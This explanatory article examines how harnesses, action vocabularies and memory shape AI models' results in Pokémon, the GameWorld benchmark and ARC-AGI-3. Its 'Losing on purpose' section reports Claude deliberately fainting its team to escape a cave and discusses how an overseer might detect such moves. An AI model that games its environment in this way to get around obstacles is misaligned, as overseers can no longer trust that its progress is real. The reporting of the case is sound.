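Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* describes what held back the two previous models. Opus 4.5 needed about 29,000 steps, each a round of reasoning, to reach an office building called Silph Co., and then 50,000 more to get through it, mainly because it ignored a key card on the floor. It needed 112,000 steps for a mansion later in the game. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in 30,000 steps in total but was stuck there for months because it did not recognize the floor switches that the player must push boulders onto.

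Jev's whole game took about a seventh as many decisions as Opus 4.5 made in that mansion alone. Jev had a guide, whereas Opus 4.5 used most of its steps there to find out how the switches worked and where the key was.

Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road, and its harness had also changed. The new harness let the model zoom in on part of the screen and store screenshots, though the account describes neither as decisive. The model could also queue longer sequences of buttons in one turn, and press A repeatedly to get through menus and dialog. One commenter argued that this makes step counts hard to compare, and that Opus 4.7 probably pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Nobody appears to have run the older models on the new harness, which would show how much the longer sequences helped. Other changes weakened the harness by removing the critic and some hints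 about how to read the screen.

When earlier Claude models became confused in a cave, they often used Dig, a move that takes the player out at once, and lost their progress on the cave's puzzles. Opus 4.7 threw away the item that teaches Dig because its bag was full. This may have been lucky, since an agent that gives up too early may do better without a quick way to leave.

### Playing from the screen alone

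When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Pokémon Red*, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". Fable 5 received raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game data. Anthropic did not publish the code, the cost, the number of steps or the number of attempts.

Qingze Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, tested the first part of the claim with a new harness of about 800 lines. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes. It could press the eight Game Boy buttons with one tool and rewrite the notes with another. Every 20 turns, a summary written by the model replaced the recent history. Playing in Chinese, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns. This cost $65.40, about forty times what Jev's decisions cost for the entire game. Hu guessed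 that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a low four-figure sum, but the in-game clock ratio used for that guess gives about 158,000 turns and $5,800.

Hu also describes the game as running in real time while the model thought, but this is doubtful. According to Fable 5's prompt, the game advances only when the model acts, and the in-game clock moved by about 19 minutes during a session of almost seven hours. That looks much more like paused play, although *Pokémon* waits for the player most of the time anyway.

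The button tool's description recommended sequences of one to five presses. Fable 5 pressed more than one button in 85% of its calls and averaged 3.3 presses per call, often taking five steps down a corridor or pressing A five times to get through a conversation. In less formal runs, Claude Opus 4.8 never went above three. Fable 5 was building its own composite actions out of primitive ones. The executor played back the whole sequence even if the first step hit a wall, so it contributed no skill of its own.

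Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports a second run without the advice about length. The average rose to 4.26 presses per turn, the longest sequence was 13, and the first badge came after about 1,110 turns. Hu attributes the faster progress to the longer sequences and a freer rule for note-taking. Multiplying turns by average presses gives about 6,000 presses to the first badge in *FireRed* and about 4,700 in *Sapphire*. If sequence length had been the only difference, the second run would have needed about 1,400 turns. Longer sequences can account for a little over half of the reduction in turns, and the rest must come from the notes, the different game and chance.

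Fable 5 also had help from its memory of Pokémon, although the harness contained no guide and the prompt told it not to rely on what it knew about the game. It wrote down that it would have to fetch "Oak's Parcel", an item that did not appear in the game until 141 turns later.

Hu also tried *Pokémon Crystal*, which is set in a different region, with the same model and harness. Over 763 turns and several restarts, Fable 5 never got across the first road. Hu attributes this to the model's recall, which was scene by scene for *FireRed* but only in outline for *Crystal*. That may be part of the reason, but Fable 5 correctly identified the town it was heading for and recognized that ledges can be crossed in only one direction, yet failed to find the gap between them. A* pathfinding with a map of the road would have found the route immediately.

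By Anthropic's account, better models can finish a famous game without composite actions. Screen-only play does not always need such a large model, either. *Training VLMs to use vision-only inputs to play games* reports that researchers had earlier shown it was possible with a trained Qwen model of eight billion parameters. But composite actions can still reduce cost and improve reliability. Running Fable 5 cost about four cents per turn for work that a path-finder does almost for free, and one awkward road in *Crystal* stopped it. By the p^N calculation, larger actions should remain useful wherever a reliable executor exists.

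| Run | What the model could choose | Help beyond the screen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red*, 2025 | Buttons, or a visible tile to walk to | Game data, notes, critic | Stuck around the third badge |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, 2025 | Buttons, or a call to a planning instance | Game data, map, reviewer | Finished |
| Claude Opus 4.7, *Red*, 2026 | Longer button sequences, zoom, saved screenshots | Marked tiles, notes | Finished |
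| Fable 5, *FireRed*, Hu's harness, 2026 | Short button sequences | Own notes | First badge in 1,785 turns |
| Jev, *Red*, 2026 | A goal from a list | Game data, guide, coaching, path-finder | Finished in 16,150 decisions |

### Is a rich harness cheating?

Viewers accused the builder of Gemini Plays Pokémon of cheating by providing the map and changing the harness during the first run. He argued in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* that the map makes up for a missing ability, because people form a mental map as they play and current language models can't. He said his changes during the run had improved Gemini's general reasoning and that he had never told it how to get through a particular place, except that it had to talk to a certain character twice. He then started a second run without such interventions. He also asked people not to treat the project as a benchmark, since Claude and Gemini had different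 tools and information.

Julian Bradshaw, who compared the two harnesses in 2025, took the stricter view that *Pokémon* measures a language model's ability only if the model plays mostly without specialized tools. Hu agrees, and found that the label "vision-only" is often unreliable. Hu examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses, and only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. Some that were advertised as playing from the screen alone added coordinates from the game's memory to every prompt.

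*Research Notes*, written by a hobbyist, tries to draw a line between the two positions. It allows a harness to compensate for things the model was not built to do, such as seeing pixel art or remembering last week, as long as the model still does the reasoning and makes the decisions. That line is hard to maintain in practice. *Research Notes* itself eventually considers a separate "Navigation Claude", and admits that this would be a lot of spoon-feeding.

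Gemini's builder has since addressed much of the criticism by removing help. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* reports that in early 2026 Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* without the map, the ready-made planning instances or the data on walkable tiles. It could still write Python programs to find routes. If "cheating" means that an engineer solved the navigation problem, this run did not cheat, because Gemini wrote the path-finder itself.

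Both camps have a point, but they are measuring different things. Someone who wants a finished game or a working robot should use the best executor available, but the model alone shouldn't get the credit. As Jev's run illustrates, if a model that can't count can win *Pokémon Red* with enough support, winning is no longer good evidence of the model's own ability. A bare harness only partly solves this problem, because a model may have memorized the walkthrough. There is a similar argument about harness effects on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark built from unfamiliar games.

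### Losing on purpose

During one of its early attempts at Mt. Moon, Claude could not find the exit, so it deliberately let its whole team faint to get out. When every creature in the player's team has fainted, the game returns the player to a Pokémon Center. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Claude then reappeared at a nearby center, wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave, and deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon.

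Claude broke no rule of the game or the harness, so an executor that checks one button press at a time would have found nothing to block. To catch the plan to lose on purpose, an overseer would have had to read Claude's reasoning or notice that a whole series of battles was going suspiciously badly. A menu like Jev's makes deliberate losing harder because it has no "lose" option, but an agent with a weak team that keeps choosing "progress" will still end up in the same Pokémon Center.

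## The same models with keyboard control and with named game actions

The Pokémon runs differed in model, map, guide and memory as well as in action vocabulary, so they can't show how much the vocabulary matters by itself. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating its effect by having the same models play the same games through two interfaces.

GameWorld, a benchmark published in April 2026, has 170 tasks, five in each of 34 browser games, including *2048*, *Pac-Man*, *Tetris*, a *Super Mario* game and a *Minecraft* clone. Models can play through two interfaces. In one, which the paper calls computer use, the model chooses keys and mouse coordinates. In the other, it picks from a list of semantic actions written for the game, such as "jump". The researchers tested 13 models, all from early 2026 or before. Three used only keys and mouse, five used only named actions,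 and five used both, which makes 18 pairs of model and interface. Only the five models that used both can be used to measure the effect of changing the interface.

### One jump through both interfaces

Suppose Mario has to jump to the right over a pit. The game pauses, and the harness sends the model a screenshot along with the rules, the task, the available controls and the format for its answer.

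With keyboard control, the model calls a tool such as press_keys(ArrowUp, ArrowRight), and the executor checks that this game permits both keys. With named actions, the model calls jump_right(). The executor looks up the name in a fixed table, finds the same two keys, and runs the same check. Ouyang and colleagues call this lookup *semantic action parsing*. It doesn't use a language model, so a given name always produces the same input.

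From then on, the two routes are identical. The executor breaks the command down into primitive actions shared by both interfaces, such as key_down, key_up and mouse_move, and sends them to the browser. The game runs for a fixed time, usually 200 to 500 milliseconds, then pauses again, so a model's response time doesn't affect the game.

Each answer may contain only one command. Two keys pressed together count as one command, but neither interface accepts a series of separate decisions, so a call such as craft_a_workbench() is invalid. A run lasts at most 100 actions.

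The model sees only the screen, while the scoring software reads the game's internal state, such as points, position and lives. If a task starts at score b and has the target τ, and the best score during the run is q, then

progress = (q − b) / (τ − b), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A player who starts at zero and scores 100 of the 400 points needed has made 25% progress. Success means reaching the target. If the character dies, the game restarts, but the action count continues and the best score still counts.

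### How large the gap is

In the following tables, the first number in each cell is for keyboard and mouse, and the second is for named actions. Seed-1.8 is from ByteDance, and the Qwen models are from Alibaba. In the runner games, the character moves forward automatically and the player dodges obstacles.

| Progress (%) | Arcade | Platformer | Puzzle | Runner | Simulation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
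| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.2 / 28.3 | 36.5 / 37.0 | 43.8 / 51.5 | 55.6 / 51.9 | 16.8 / 16.6 | 38.3 / 39.3 |
| Seed-1.8 | 31.1 / 33.5 | 40.3 / 34.6 | 52.0 / 48.7 | 50.6 / 51.2 | 11.0 / 18.8 | 39.8 / 39.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 23.5 / 25.6 | 34.6 / 37.8 | 35.6 / 39.1 | 51.0 / 51.1 | 10.7 / 10.0 | 33.6 / 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.2 / 23.2 | 35.2 / 29.5 | 29.7 / 33.3 | 51.0 / 50.4 | 1.7 / 3.6 | 31.4 / 30.8 |
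| Qwen3-VL-30B | 26.8 / 20.3 | 31.9 / 36.5 | 27.6 / 26.1 | 50.3 / 51.1 | 2.2 / 3.5 | 30.8 / 30.6 |

| Success (%) | Arcade | Platformer | Puzzle | Runner | Simulation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.6 / 5.7 | 22.5 / 22.5 | 20.0 / 25.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 10.0 / 15.0 | 19.4 / 20.6 |
| Seed-1.8 | 8.6 / 11.4 | 25.0 / 22.5 | 25.7 / 22.9 | 27.5 / 27.5 | 5.0 / 10.0 | 20.0 / 20.0 |
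| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 5.7 / 8.6 | 20.0 / 22.5 | 14.3 / 14.3 | 27.5 / 27.5 | 5.0 / 0.0 | 15.9 / 16.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.7 / 5.7 | 22.5 / 17.5 | 8.6 / 8.6 | 25.0 / 27.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 14.1 / 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 8.6 / 2.9 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 25.0 / 27.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 12.9 / 12.4 |

Named actions raised overall progress by 1.8 points for Qwen3-VL-Plus and 1.0 for Claude, but lowered it by 0.8 for Seed-1.8, 0.6 for the larger open Qwen model and 0.2 for the smaller one. The average gain was about a quarter of a point. The gap between the models and human players was far larger. The best of the 18 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash with named actions, reached 41.9% progress. With the same limit of 100 actions, a graduate student who had never seen the games reached 64.1%, and another who had practiced reached 82.6%.

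Ouyang and colleagues reran the whole benchmark ten times for each of the two open Qwen models with each interface. The smaller model averaged 30.9% progress with keys and 30.7% with named actions, and the larger one averaged 30.4% and 30.1%. The standard deviation across runs was 0.5 to 1.1 points. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of named actions of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the smaller model and −0.9 to +0.3 for the larger. If named actions help these two models at all under these conditions, they help by less than a point.

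The other three models have only one run per interface. If their scores vary between runs as much as the smaller Qwen model's, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from chance alone. Claude's gain is smaller than that, and Qwen3-VL-Plus's gain is barely larger.

Some gaps within genres are large, but they don't all favor the same interface. Named actions scored 7.7 points higher for Claude in puzzles and 7.8 points higher for Seed in simulations. Keyboard control scored 6.5 points higher for the smaller open Qwen model in arcade games, and 5.7 points higher for both Seed and the larger Qwen model in platformers. Each genre has only 20 to 40 tasks, so chance has more influence within genres than overall, and differences of three or four points between single runs are unremarkable. A few of the larger gaps may be real effects, but together they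 don't show a general advantage for either interface.

Ouyang and colleagues also show two Mario runs by the same model side by side, one with each interface, and attribute the way they diverge to the interface. This is weak evidence, because two runs with the same interface can also diverge.

### Why names made so little difference

The keyboard prompt already explains what the keys do. In *2048*, the keyboard list contains "ArrowUp: Slide all tiles up" and the named-action list contains "move_up: Slide all tiles up", so the model only has to copy a different word to make the same move. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model would do if it had to discover what the keys do, in which case a meaningful name would provide much more information.

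Named actions should also help when a model has chosen what to click but can't locate it precisely. In *Minesweeper*, a model with named actions writes reveal_cell with a label from a1 to i9, and the executor supplies the coordinates. A model with a mouse has to find the cell in the picture. But only *Minesweeper* and the *Minecraft* clone require the mouse during play, and they account for 10 of the 170 tasks. Even a gain of 20 points on all ten would raise the overall score by only 1.2 points. The two games belong to the puzzle and simulation genres, the only ones in which named actions did better on average, by about two points each. The results vary too much across the five models for this to be more than weak evidence.

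More importantly, none of the named actions lasts longer than the key press it replaces. Jump_right, for example, is a semantic action but not a composite one. The model still makes up to 100 decisions, any of which can go wrong, and the executor doesn't find routes or solve puzzles for it. With Jev's menu in *Pokémon Red*, by contrast, the model could delegate hundreds of button presses at a time. GameWorld tests the naming of actions and, in two games, the precision of pointing, but not the length of actions.

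Many failures also had nothing to do with how actions were expressed. In *Flappy Bird*, the right choice can be to flap in one screenshot and wait in a nearly identical one, so a model that misjudges the moment fails whether it writes "flap" or "Space". Ouyang and colleagues sorted the games into five levels by the main skill they require. With both interfaces, models did best in games that require symbolic reasoning or quick reactions, and worst in games that require basic timing or open-ended management, such as running a shop.

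The researchers tested both interfaces only on models that already had computer-use abilities. A model without computer-use training might depend more on named actions, and these results can't rule that out.

The two vocabularies don't match perfectly either. In *Fireboy and Watergirl*, a puzzle game in which two characters cooperate, the published list of named actions has jumps to the left and right but none straight up, while the keyboard list has all three. A model with named actions can therefore do slightly less in that game, which could cause it to make a little less progress.

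### Invalid actions

In GameWorld, models rarely made invalid moves with keyboard and mouse, so choosing from a short list of named actions could do little to reduce them. The five models that played both ways all had invalid-move rates below 0.1% with keyboard and mouse. With named actions, four of them stayed below 0.1%, while the smaller open Qwen model rose to 2.7%. GLM-4.6V, which played only with named actions, had the highest rate in the benchmark, at 8.3%.

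Ouyang and colleagues separate two kinds of error. In the first, the model produces no usable tool call, for example because it answers in ordinary prose or runs out of space before finishing the call. In the second, the call is complete but uses an action outside the vocabulary, such as a mouse click in a keyboard game. Nearly all of the smaller Qwen model's errors were of the first kind, as were 7.6 of the 8.3 points in GLM's error rate. Better action names wouldn't have fixed these errors, because the models had trouble with the answer format. UI-TARS, a small model that played only with keys and mouse, had an error rate of 0.4%, almost entirely from the second kind.

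The rates would be somewhat higher with a stricter executor. GameWorld's executor accepts "left" for "ArrowLeft", and it can replace a disallowed key with an allowed one that has the same meaning.

In this setup, the two interfaces offer much the same control over what an agent can do. Each game has a list of permitted keys and a setting for mouse clicks, and the executor ignores everything else, including attempts to reach the operating system. The executor checks keys after translating action names into them, so it blocks a forbidden key even if someone has mistakenly given it a harmless-sounding name. Neither interface prevents a valid but foolish move, such as walking into a lava pool.

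### What the model remembers of its own moves

The effect of memory did differ between the interfaces. The harness can include earlier turns in the prompt, each with its screenshot, the model's reasoning and the action. Ouyang and colleagues varied the number of these turns for the larger open Qwen model.

| Remembered turns | Progress, keys and mouse | Progress, named actions | Input tokens, keys and mouse | Input tokens, named actions |
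|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.3% | 30.0% | 1,891 | 1,278 |
| 1 | 29.0% | 30.1% | 3,771 | 2,171 |
| 2 | 28.7% | 30.6% | 5,627 | 3,052 |

When the agent remembered two turns, named actions scored 1.9 points higher than keyboard control, a larger gap than any in the main results. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a history of named actions preserves what the agent was trying to do, whereas with key presses the model has to work this out by combining them with the screenshots. That is plausible, since a person reading the log would have the same problem. But memory also made the keyboard prompts much longer, and the added length may explain the gap instead. Memory also slowed play, from 7.2 to 12.8 seconds per step with keys and from 5.5 to 8.6 with named actions. The whole pattern rests on one model and differences of one or two points, so it needs repeating.

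In the cost figures for the main runs, Qwen3-VL-Plus averaged 3,675 input tokens per step with named actions and 2,112 with keys. For the related model in the memory test, similar counts correspond to two remembered turns with names and none with keys. This suggests that each interface had about the amount of memory that suited it best. With one or two remembered turns for both, names would have scored a point or two higher than keys. If this holds up, the main comparison may have hidden part of the benefit of names.

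The longer prompts also made named actions more expensive. Running all 170 tasks with Claude cost $244 with named actions and $172 with keyboard control. Claude also had to give a short reason for each choice when using named actions, whereas with keyboard control it could not write any text outside the tool call.

### With the clock running

GameWorld-RT is a variant in which the game continues while the model thinks. Ouyang and colleagues tested the two open Qwen models on it.

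| Model and interface | Seconds per step | Success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, keys and mouse | 6.2 | 17.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, named actions | 6.4 | 16.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, keys and mouse | 2.4 | 15.6% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, named actions | 3.4 | 15.6% | 32.9% |

Again, the interface made almost no difference to the scores, although the smaller model took a second longer per step with named actions.

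Although this test is harder, every score is higher than in the paused version, probably because these runs contain far more play. With the game paused between actions, 100 actions of 200 to 500 milliseconds amount to 20 to 50 seconds of play. At 2.4 to 6.4 seconds per step, the same 100 actions take between four and eleven minutes, which leaves time for many restarts, and only the best score counts. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two versions directly.

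### Later results on the same games

The comparison of keyboard control with named actions appears not to have been repeated on newer models. *GameVerse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also offers both semantic actions and control through the screen, in 15 well-known games, but it was built to test whether models improve after watching their own failures and tutorial videos. It measures progress with the help of vision-language models (models that take in images as well as text), whereas GameWorld reads the game's state, so GameVerse is less suited to detecting a gap of a point or two.

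Scores on GameWorld have risen without any change to the list of actions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Move?*, trained three small Qwen models on 1,024 positions from *2048*. From each position, the software tried every move, let the untrained model continue for up to nine more decisions, and repeated this four times. Moves that led to higher average scores earned a higher reward in training. The models then played all 170 tasks with GameWorld's named actions and paused play. Progress rose from 13.3% to 36.9% for the two-billion-parameter model, from 11.3% to 40.5% for the four-billion model, and from 28.8% to 41.8% for the nine-billion model.

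Even the smallest of these gains is about seven times the largest overall difference between keys and names. The training can hardly have taught much about running games, yet the middle model improved from 8.2% to 49.7% on them. It probably learned more general habits, such as answering in the required format and trying something else when an action has no effect. Both habits are part of grounding, and a model can lack them even when every action has a clear name.

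Changing the harness can help too. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.6 Sol take notes, search all past frames and enlarge them. With this harness, the model did better on GameWorld than the novice human player, and much better than it did with a minimal harness. The gap between models and a novice human that Ouyang and colleagues reported in April had closed by October.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, varied the length of an action, which GameWorld had kept constant. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, played 31 tasks without pauses, most of them among the hardest in their games. In one condition, it chose a single named action at a time. In two others, each answer added three or six seconds of key presses to a queue, which the game executed while the model prepared its next answer. In the last condition, the model wrote a program that read the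 screen and pressed the keys, and revised it between attempts.

| What one answer covers | Progress | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One named action | 25.0% | 7.3% |
| Three seconds of key presses | 21.8% | 5.7% |
| Six seconds of key presses | 26.5% | 11.3% |
| A whole program | 32.3% | 14.5% |

Longer plans helped in some genres and hurt in others. Compared with single named actions, the six-second queue raised progress from 10.3% to 23.0% in platformers and from 46.6% to 56.7% in puzzles. Single actions did better in arcade and runner games, presumably because a plan made six seconds ago is of little use against an obstacle that has just appeared. The queued version also gave the model a longer visual history and took about three times as long to answer, so vocabulary isn't the only difference between the two.

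The program's lead may come partly from retries, because its score is the best of up to eight one-minute attempts, while the other scores come from single three-minute runs. If the six-second player also keeps the best of four runs, it reaches 36.9%, more than the average program. But four rounds of program writing reach 50.3% by the same measure, so retries probably don't explain the whole lead.

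Playing a game through a program also requires a model that can write the program. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) tested this ability on 16 browser games with predictable rules and paused play. Even strong models that could describe a screenshot fluently often failed to write a program that played reliably.

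## ARC-AGI-3, where actions have numbers and no names

Both interfaces in GameWorld told the model what each input does, so the comparison didn't test how a model copes when it has to find that out for itself. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, does test this. Its buttons have numbers instead of names, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), includes the whole system prompt, which opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest of the prompt only explains that the game will carry out the last action in the reply and that the model will see its reply again on the next turn.

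### Seven buttons and a reset

The model sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, each with a number from 0 to 15 that stands for a color. Nothing moves until the model acts, so this is paused play. ARC Prize's *Actions* and the related documentation define the complete action vocabulary:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| RESET | Starts or restarts the game or level |
| ACTION1 to ACTION4 | Depends on the game |
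| ACTION5 | Depends on the game, for example interact, rotate or fire |
| ACTION6, with x and y from 0 to 63 | Depends on the game, for example click, place a tile or shoot |
| ACTION7 | Undo, in games that support it |

Each game exposes only some of these actions and lists them with every new frame. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the executor accepts an action name in plain text or JSON containing exactly one action, and prompts again if the JSON is malformed. There are no composite actions.

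A player can try five buttons in five turns. ACTION6 is harder to test because it can click any of 4,096 cells, and the game doesn't show which of them respond. The model has to use the picture to choose which shapes to click.

### What a number leaves out

A language model has read many texts in which W means forward and the space bar means jump. The word "jump" also hints at when to use it, since people write about jumping over pits. The name ACTION5 gives no such hint, and a model that learned in one game that ACTION5 rotates a piece may be wrong to expect the same in the next. The designers also left out letters, digits, recognizable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The games' public names are four-character codes. A model can't draw on a remembered walkthrough the way Claude Fable 5 did in *Pokémon FireRed*.

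ARC Prize does, however, describe ACTION1 to ACTION4 as "semantically mapped" to up, down, left and right, and human players press W, S, A and D or the arrow keys. A model could have learned this convention if the documentation was in its training data, while people get it from the keyboard. ARC Prize notes in its testing policy that humans have the same input actions as models. That is true, but an arrow key shows which direction it stands for, and the name ACTION3 doesn't.

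Numbered actions also make an agent harder to oversee. An overseer reading a log can't tell what ACTION5 did without knowing the game, and one who wanted to forbid shooting would have to know which games use ACTION5 to shoot.

### Working out a button from two grids

In this invented level, a player presses ACTION1 and compares the grids:

```
Before          After ACTION1
5 5 5 5 5       5 5 5 5 5
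5 0 0 3 5       5 0 0 3 5
5 0 5 0 5       5 9 5 0 5
5 9 0 0 5       5 0 0 0 5
5 5 5 5 5       5 5 5 5 5
```

Two cells changed. The simplest explanation is that the 9 is an object and ACTION1 moves it up one cell, but the 9 might instead rise every turn whatever the player does, or ACTION1 might move it towards the 3. The player presses ACTION2 and the 9 goes back down, which makes both alternatives less likely. ACTION3 changes nothing, so either it has no use here or it pushes the 9 left into the wall. ACTION4 moves the 9 right, which makes "left" the better guess for ACTION3.

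The player then presses ACTION4, ACTION1 and ACTION1, and the 9 lands on the 3. The player learns that this was the goal only when the level ends. The attempt took seven actions, counting the blocked one. Someone who knew the controls and the goal would have needed four.

ARC Prize scores efficiency, and thinking is free: only actions sent to the game count. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, then

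level score = (h / a)², with a cap slightly above 100%.

If the baseline player also needed seven actions, the agent scores 100%. If the arrow keys helped the baseline player finish in four, the agent gets (4/7)², or 33%. Against that four-action baseline, an agent that takes 20 actions gets 4%. ARC Prize ends the attempt at that point because it stops agents at five times the human baseline.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that scores 33% on the first level while it learns the buttons, and 100% on the other four, still scores about 95% overall. Learning the controls therefore lowers the score only slightly if the agent remembers them, but an agent that forgets has to relearn them on every level and loses more points on the later ones.

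The squaring is disputed. *ARC-AGI-3* treats a linear rule as too generous because an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. In *momom2's shortform*, the pseudonymous critic momom2 sees no good reason for the harsher penalty and also considers the human baseline very noisy.

### What counts as human performance

Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, without instructions. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished all its levels. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by number of actions, fewest first, and uses the upper median as the baseline, which is third place among four or five finishers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the baseline was the second-best player until April 14, 2026. The current standard is therefore easier to meet.

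A score of 100% still doesn't represent the average person, because each level's baseline leaves out people who gave up on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The post also contains the main objection to how ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models.

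### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models. At launch, the four leading models each scored below 1% on them. By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score. The most recent figures, from early December, are in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

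| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.2% | – |
| Grok 4.20 | March 2026 | 0.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November–December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
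| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It supplies no tools, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the model company's own memory features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to summarize long histories (compaction). Both harnesses offer the same numbered buttons, so the action vocabulary does not explain the large gaps between the last two columns.

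### The same model with more memory

OpenAI's engineers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished *Pokémon FireRed* from the screen alone, did badly on ARC-AGI-3's simple puzzles. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see only its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 full frames. After that, the model could no longer see the frame showing what happened when it first tried ACTION3.

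With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens.

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with and without the adapter. At maximum reasoning effort, the adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost from $26,098 to $17,332, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort without it. Remembering what the buttons do helped more than thinking harder about them each time, though the adapter also preserves everything else the model has worked out.

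### Do the gains carry over to unseen games?

OpenAI had demonstrated memory settings like these with Sol on the public games, and Astra's near-perfect score came from games its developers had not seen.

Harnesses designed for the benchmark have a less consistent record. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers hadn't seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model search its own history by running Python code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with and without it.

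*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further with a harness called Schema. The model writes a program to predict what each action will do, checks it against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. This puts the reasoning from the invented level above into code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema and 13.33% without it. However, all of these games were public, and Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a score below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the total.

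The launch-time finding that specially engineered harnesses don't transfer to unseen games now looks too strong, given later competition results. Entries in the ARC Prize contest play games that the foundation guards even more closely. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize (2026), Tufa's entry for an earlier milestone prize was a small open model that played by writing and running Python, much like the Duke harness. Contest entries can also include training aimed at the benchmark, so the harness may explain only part of the score.

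### Why ARC Prize publishes two numbers

ARC Prize wants its official scores to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. Human participants at the testing center get no briefing and no tools. If an engineer builds knowledge of the games into a model's harness, the score partly reflects the engineer's knowledge. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The foundation lists self-reported results from specialized harnesses on a separate community leaderboard.

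momom2 objects that refusing harnesses rules out the obvious next step for improving on this kind of problem. OpenAI's objection is narrower. Every test includes choices about memory and settings, and the official harness had switched off features that OpenAI's models are trained with and that its customers use. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. As The Decoder reports, he called general-purpose settings acceptable if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them, while harnesses built for the benchmark remain off limits. He conceded "a potential parity issue" between companies with different settings. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both conditions and labeled each one.

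This compromise is sensible, but the standard column is less neutral than it looks. Without retained reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 30 points lower and Gemini 4 Argon 48 points lower, so a ranking by that column partly reflects how well each model manages with written notes. Comparing scores across columns is worse. Constantin points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still an eightfold improvement.

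### What the scores reveal about learning actions

To finish a level, an agent has to read the grid, learn what the buttons do, guess the goal, remember all of this and plan a route. Failing at any one of these can leave it with no score, so the scores from March are poor evidence that models couldn't learn the buttons. Opus 4.6 jumped to 97.1% in one game with the same buttons and grid format, which indicates that its earlier failure there was not caused by an inability to read the grid.

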